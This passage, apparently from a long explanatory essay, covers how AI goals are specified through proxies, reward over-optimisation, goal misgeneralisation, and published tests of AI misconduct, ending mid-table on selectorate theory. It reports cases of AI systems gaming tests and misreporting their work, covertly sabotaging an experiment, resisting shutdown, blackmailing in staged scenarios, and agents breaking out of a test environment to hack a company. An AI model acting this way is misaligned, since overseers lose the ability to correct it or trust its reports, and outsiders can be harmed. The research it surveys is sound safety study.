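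The paperclip maximiser is a good illustration of how a machine could understand what people want without acting on it, and could kill people without hating them. It also gives a good reason not to assume that a capable agent will let itself be switched off. But it can't provide a probability for the second premise, that the agent's goal would leave people out. Orthogonality implies only that such a goal is possible, and the theorems start from random goals, which no developer would deliberately choose. Estimating the probability requires evidence about how developers specify goals and what training does with them.

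## Why is it hard to give an AI the right goal?

Developers shape a present-day language model's behaviour through several rounds of training rather than by writing a final goal into it. Each round relies on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. The model's goals, if it has any, come from those proxies and from how it generalises to situations that training didn't cover.

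### Where the proxies come in

In *pretraining*, the text-prediction stage, developers want the model to learn about the world, but they only measure how well it predicts what people wrote. People also write falsehoods, so a model with no further training will continue a conspiracy theorist's post with more conspiracy theory, because that is the most likely continuation. Developers then usually train the model to imitate sample answers, and the proxy becomes what the people who wrote those samples consider a good answer.

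Next, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists such choices among the tasks of the paid workers who help improve its models. Because people can't rate every answer that training produces, developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. It is therefore trained on a prediction of people's approval, which is itself a proxy for usefulness.

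An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how giving an AI a goal can go wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, released on 25 April 2025, flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the changes weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". A user may click thumbs-up because an answer is right or because it is pleasant, and the click doesn't show which.

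OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a problem that took months to trace. The company had used a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The reward applied only to that style, but the habit also spread to other responses.

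For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the human rater with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Persuasive wording doesn't affect such a check, but code can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes models that are supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Many instead list the label of each example, and the checker accepts this because it tests only those labels. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well on the measure without doing the intended task.

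### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Exam results may be a fair guide to what pupils know until teachers start drilling pupils on past papers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about one form of this problem, the case Russell described, in which an objective covers only some of the things people care about.

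Suppose a delivery firm has 10 units of resources to divide between delivery speed, *x*, and rest for its drivers, *y*. The true value of a division is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The firm's program, however, has only one objective, which is to raise *x*. The firm starts with 2 units on each and 6 unspent.

| | *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True value, √*x* + √*y* |
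|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 6 units unspent | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| All spare units spent on speed | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Rest stripped to zero | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Best possible division | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

At first the incomplete objective does a lot of good, because the program is using resources that nobody else needed. Once the spare units run out, it can raise *x* only by taking from *y*. At that point more speed adds value at a rate of 1/(2√8) ≈ 0.18 per unit, while losing rest removes value at a rate of 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.35 per unit. Each further transfer causes a larger net loss than the last. The proxy still rises to 10, so a manager who looks only at *x* sees steady improvement.

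The firm still ends up better off than it started, with a true value of 3.16 compared with 2.83, because losing all rest reduces true value by only a limited amount in this example. With natural logarithms in place of the square roots, the loss has no limit. True value then starts at 1.39, peaks at 2.77, and falls to −0.01 when *y* is 0.1 and to −4.6 when *y* is 0.001.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, pushing an incomplete proxy far enough brings true value below any level one cares to name. Roughly, the conditions are:

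- Everything people value draws on a shared limit, so nothing can rise forever unless something else falls.
- Extra amounts of each thing bring less and less value, or use up more and more of the shared resource.
- The proxy omits something people value, stays fixed, and the system pushes it as far as it will go.
- The omitted thing can fall low enough to do the damage.

Formally, the first two conditions mean that, for every level of value *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, a state that is too extreme in any direction is either impossible or bad. The result holds whatever optimisation method the system uses.

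The theorem's conditions are strict, though. A better road could improve both speed and rest, and a firm that reads its drivers' complaints will change the target before *y* reaches zero. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the peak comes. It supports Russell's warning about a powerful system that pursues one unchanging objective, but it doesn't show that every imperfect objective is dangerous.

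Two remedies can be tried in the same model. If the program must leave *y* at 2, it stops at a value of 4.24. If someone then tells it to raise *y* at the expense of *x* for a while, it can reach 4.47. But protecting omitted values is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. Changing the objective works only if the system moves slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from intervening.

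### How far can developers push a proxy?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, the team used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

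They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to possible answers. They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the model itself. The gold reward *R*, which counts as the true reward here, followed these formulas:

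Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α reflects the early gains and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces them, and both take different values for the two methods. The best-of-*n* curve peaks where its slope is zero, at *d* = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, true reward would peak at 1 when *d* = 2 and return to its starting level when *d* = 4. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and its predictions were good up to 60,000.

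Simple measurement error can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher true reward on average, though the gain would be smaller than it appeared. A fall suggests the model is finding answers for which the proxy is badly wrong. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but the size of the language model made little difference to over-optimisation. Versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts) peaked at almost the same distance.

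Some newer methods train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of people's.

The 2022 formulas left open how much more data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

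√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They proved this in a simplified model and then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, where it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with. Data is also a slow remedy. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain means raising *M* to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but that the benefits shrink with each round.

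Automatic checkers can also reward wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts half of a model's answers, and a tenth of the accepted ones are wrong. Then 45% of the model's answers are both accepted and right. If training raises acceptance to 80% but half of the accepted answers are now wrong, that share falls to 40%, even though the model's reward has gone up. Moya and colleagues show that, in general, nobody can detect this from the training record alone, however complete it is, because the prompts, answers and checker's verdicts would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong.

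*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked this divergence in a model that was learning legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

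### The right reward can still produce the wrong goal

All the failures so far involve a faulty measure, but *goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the measure is exactly right. The system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. An AI-controlled character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else is worth any. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the character still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

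The reward contained no error, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so the score could not favour either. The network learned whichever was easier, which was apparently to go right. In a related maze experiment, an agent was trained to find a yellow line, so its training never distinguished colour from shape. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

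Success rates can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training helped a great deal, even when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered across the rightmost fifth of each level could cope with coins anywhere. This supports MacAskill's point about testing and retraining. However, these researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. Developers of a general-purpose system can't list every unintended goal that fits its training, and some test situations are hard to stage, such as one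 in which nobody can correct the system any more.

For a language model, one such unintended goal is to please the grader, the person or program that scores its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this goal in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders liked one style of code and OpenAI's leaders liked another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If a model follows the grader, each copy should write in the style that graders like in its own documents. Later versions sided with the grader more than early ones did, while their preferences among other authorities changed little.

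Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader wouldn't remove the problem, because a model that has learned to satisfy the grader may behave differently where nobody is grading. Their experiment shows that the CoinRun problem isn't confined to simple games, though it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, since safety training came later.

### Don't language models already know what people mean?

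Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models can usually tell what their makers intend. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett recalls a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett argues that GPT-4 generally does what people intend and can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. He concludes that specifying human values is easier than Soares and his colleagues had suggested.

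Their reply is the same as the one to Pinker, that a machine can understand a goal without acting on it. The 2017 technical agenda of Soares's institute, which Barnett quotes, compares this to contraception, since people can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use birth control. Barnett accepts this distinction. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that GPT-4 might conceivably predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that good behaviour in training generalises well.

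Some evidence suggests that an AI can understand what a user wants and still not do it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that tests AI systems, describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, o3 found the answer the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing check. When METR asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its cheating did fit. METR also suggests that models may treat such tests as games in which unusual solutions are fair play. These cases don't show that o3 has a hidden long-term goal.

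Barnett's point does have a practical use. If a language model can judge outcomes about as well as a person, developers can use it to score another model's behaviour. But the judge then becomes a reward model, and its good record on ordinary answers doesn't show how well it will judge answers that another system has optimised to score highly.

### Better ways to specify a goal

Russell proposes that machines should be uncertain about what people want and should treat human choices as evidence. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine instead defers to an owner who knows whether the plan is good, the plan goes ahead only if it is, and the expected value is 6. A machine that aims to serve its owner's goals therefore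 has a reason not to disable its off switch.

That reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident. If the owner errs with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting alone when *e* is below 40%. For a machine that is 95% sure of its plan, asking is better only if the owner errs less than 5% of the time. The machine also has to notice when it should be unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) tested CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help, and this consistently improved their results. But agents that decided when to ask based on their internal state asked only after things had gone wrong. That state apparently didn't represent the coin, so a coin in the wrong place didn't make them unsure.

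Anthropic already trains its commercial Claude models towards values set out in a document it calls a constitution, including, it says, Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. A document can cover far more than a single score, and people can read it and debate it openly. Language models can use such a document because they grasp ordinary meaning, but it affects them only through training, which still needs examples or scores. Claude Opus 5 scored particularly well on adherence to the constitution, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to please graders might also do well on such tests.

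Developers can also limit how hard a system optimises. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual method, a penalty based on how far the model has moved from a reference version. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't improve the true reward achieved at a given distance. Distance is an imperfect guide to danger, because a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. The legal model lost a third of its accuracy between steps 15 and 45 while its logged KL divergence, a measure of this distance, stayed below 0.01.

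*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Taylor's 2016 work among proposals to limit optimisation. Taylor proposed that a system pick at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might ordinarily take. If one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, the system's risk is at most ten in a million per choice. But the system will rarely find anything much better than a person would have, and a company racing its rivals may not accept that.

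Independent checks can supply information missing from the training record. Moya and colleagues had an auditor reveal whether some of the accepted answers were really correct, and used the results to adjust training. When this correction was strong enough to outweigh the original reward, wrong answers became rarer and correct ones more common. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating is riskier because it can teach the model to hide its reasoning while it continues to cheat, as Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. Audits avoid this problem only while the auditor can tell correct answers from ones that merely look correct, which METR expects to become harder as models improve.

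## Do today's AI systems pursue goals nobody intended?

Since 2025, researchers have caught leading AI models cheating on tasks, sabotaging experiments, blackmailing fictional managers and disabling their shutdown scripts. They disagree about the cause. A model may break a rule because its instructions conflict, because training rewarded it for passing checks by any means, or because it has a goal of its own that it would also pursue in other situations. The paperclip argument assumes an agent with a goal of its own, but a single transcript is often consistent with all three explanations.

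### Cheating on ordinary tasks

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in safety tests. It includes the rate at which agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. At the high end, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Models from the same company can differ widely. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

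Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scoring program. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. That could be carelessness rather than deceit, so the cheating rates combine several kinds of failure.

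Results also depend on the task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from cybersecurity tests in which an agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models cheated at least once without being prompted to. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. OpenAI and Anthropic models hold the top seven places in Gray Swan's ranking, so a good score on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another.

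Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others attacked systems that were not the target. In one test, a configuration error made the task impossible to complete normally. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, models that AISI questioned afterwards called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI cautions that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

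A search for test answers also led to the attack on Hugging Face that Dario Amodei cited in September. According to InternetUA, the OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the company while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. They were apparently trying to do well on the test.

Cheating is hard to count. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. AISI used an automated monitor and treats its figures as lower bounds. The US standards institute, NIST, had people confirm every successful cheat it reported, but warns that its search tool may have missed others.

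Evidence from everyday use is weaker still. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 622 as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking, and rated 121 incidents as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't show how often these problems occur, because the number of tasks agents completed without incident is unknown.

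### How cheating spreads

Agents increasingly work in groups, and one agent's cheating can lead others to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

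Seeing a cheat shows an agent how to cheat, and it may also suggest that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated these effects by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected", which suggests that the demonstration has a large effect even without approval. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no work at all.

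A Google DeepMind experiment had a similar result. It told 100 agents to prove mathematical statements without cheating, and a program checked their proofs. One agent found that it could change the meaning of a theorem's symbols, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fakes and reused them. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before the trick helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited fakes, warned others or filed complaints, more than the 14% that cheated, but they had no way to stop the fraud.

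Such incidents can make cheating seem to spread between agents more easily than it does. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board. An agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read it may have been the most likely to misbehave anyway. Vaid's experiments largely avoid this problem because the experimenter controlled what the agents saw.

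### From cheating to wider misconduct

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that reward hacking on programming tasks, learned in its production training, could lead to broader misconduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the same idea by training models on tasks they could pass by cheating. Misalignment scores rose clearly at about the point where a model learned to cheat, while models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

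When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, models still learned to cheat, but their wider misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*. One explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it cheats against its developers' wishes, but not when it cheats with their permission.

Models trained on invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour came to describe it that way, and they maintained this view in debate. They still became more widely misaligned once they learned to cheat. A model's statements about its values can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

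### Blackmail and sabotage in staged dilemmas

In its best-known tests, from June 2025, Anthropic gave models a goal and a harmful way to protect it. In one, a model working as a company's email agent could infer from fictional messages that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", models could cause an executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert.

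*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up with newer models and less melodramatic scenarios. In one, the model is a research agent at an AI company, and its team plans an experiment that would stop another model from reporting on its internal states. The agent's message history shows that it objected and its manager overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced essential data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted the change only when the manager asked pointed questions.

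Eleven other models went through the same scenario, also 20 times each. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team what it had done.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A model that never acted covertly in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

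### Do models resist being switched off?

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

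Instructions to accept shutdown reduced resistance more in some models than in others. When Palisade put the instructions in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the message said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Palisade also tried putting the instruction in the *system prompt*, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

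Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that the models were confused about priorities. The user had told them to finish the problems, but also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. The team ran each version of a similar test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
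|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Clear instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. Zero failures in those 1,000 runs is strong evidence that this exact wording works, since it rules out a true failure rate much above 0.3%. A small replication for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, used Palisade's code on o4-mini and found that resistance fell from about 15% to zero, with 100 runs for each version. These results don't show that other wordings or tasks are safe, and Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's own.

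The two teams disagree less than the headlines suggest. Palisade's researchers also think much of the resistance comes from a push to finish the task rather than a general wish to survive. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that instrumental convergence predicts this, because the model stays on to do its job. In the commenter's view, explicit instructions outweigh this reasoning only for now. Someone replied that avoiding a shutdown that would interrupt the current task is different from having a general tendency, acquired in training, to avoid being switched off. The experiments fit the narrower explanation, but they neither establish a general tendency nor rule one out.

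Thorstad adds that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had stayed on, so the test can't show that they would resist shutdown to keep doing something catastrophic. He also notes that the most persistent problem occurred in only one of the thirteen models. Google DeepMind still sees a risk of accidents, because users can't foresee every conflict between their instructions.

### Are researchers reading too much into the tests?

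*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) argues that studies of *scheming*, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, rely too much on anecdotes, lack proper controls, have no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describe their results in exaggerated terms. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Those projects produced famous anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

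One example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve an image puzzle and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and operated the browser. In another study, experimenters told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, then presented those answers as a warning about models hiding their abilities. The result fits a simpler explanation, that the models were following instructions.

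Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing how models handle conflicting instructions in a harmless scenario, such as choosing between two desserts. If a model wavers there too, its wavering between a maths task and a shutdown command may be no more sinister. They compare models to actors, who can play gangsters convincingly without being inclined to crime.

More recent work answers part of this criticism. AISI's count of cheating and Vaid's label experiments don't depend on anecdotes, and Vaid's include the kind of controls Summerfield and colleagues asked for. As for contrived scenarios, Fortune (2026) reported a Google DeepMind finding that self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that such language is very rare in business use. Song, who worked on tests of "peer preservation", in which models protect other models, replied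 that those tests contained no such language. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism after the two had a friendly history.

Lynch and colleagues present their scenarios as early warnings rather than estimates of how often agents misbehave in practice. That is a fair use of a contrived test, which can reveal a weakness before an agent has access to anything important. The researchers also cite a real case in which a volunteer on a software project rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack to pressure the volunteer into reversing the decision. Whether the agent was playing a role makes little difference to the volunteer, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the agent would do elsewhere, so the sceptics' criticism still applies to such predictions.

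### Can training remove these failures?

Anthropic's later research partly supports the role-playing explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and didn't prepare it to act as an agent. In the blackmail test, the model apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI from fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

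The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, this reduced average misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that included the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own moral dilemmas, reduced misconduct just as much and generalised better. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios resembling the test can lower the test score without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere, and so hide the problem.

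Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for fixes. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on one of ten failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in small open models. They could test a new training method every half hour or so. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

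closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed half the gap on two of three benchmarks and none of it on the other, the ordinary average would be one third, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by raising the score on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

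The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The comparison favoured the AI, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

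These results are strong evidence against the idea that misbehaviour is unavoidable in capable models, but they apply to failures that someone has already learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI-run safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues also caught their automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts produced a method reported in their paper.

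### How close is loss of control?

*Loss of control* means a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment whose 2026 edition appeared in February, AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, the propensity to use that capability, and the opportunity to do so. The report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities.

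Part of that judgement is now out of date. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

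Besides breaking in, a system that escaped would have to obtain computing power and keep running while skilled people tried to stop it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them. METR judges that agents would need abilities well beyond those it has observed to run an operation that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. The February assessment therefore still looks right about lasting escape, though the gap between what agents can do and what escape requires has probably narrowed.

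Agents have more opportunity to cause harm as companies give them access to code, email and money. Models may also become harder to monitor as they improve, according to AISI research cited by The Decoder. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can harm outsiders without meeting all three conditions.

Propensity is the hardest condition to judge, because most of the misconduct served an assigned task. An agent with a lasting goal of its own would pursue it across unrelated tasks and would sometimes sacrifice its assigned work for it. Vaid's agents kept cheating when given a new problem, but they were still trying to pass the test they faced. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors in one run and warned the investors in another, which doesn't suggest a stable aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage comes closer to showing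 such a goal, since it ruined its assigned work to protect another model. But the researchers had written a message history in which Gemini had already objected to the experiment, so the test can't show whether it would have developed that concern by itself.

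## How could AI let a few people seize or keep power?

An AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly would have none of the faults described so far, but it could help that owner take over a country. The worry arises because rulers depend on people who can refuse their orders. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line obeyed, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office the following August.

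### How many supporters does a ruler need?

*Selectorate theory*, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003), explains much of how rulers behave by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate*, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W a few hundred generals and senior officials.

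Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to hand out and a selectorate of 100,000. A rival offers to share out the whole sum, but would pick a new coalition at random from the selectorate. A supporter who switches sides therefore has a chance of W/S of getting a share worth $100 million/W. This simplified version of the theory gives the following figures:

| Supporters needed (W) | Equal share of the money | Chance of a place under the rival | Expected gain from switching | Least the ruler must pay in total |
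|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | 10% | $1,000 | $10 million |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $1 million |
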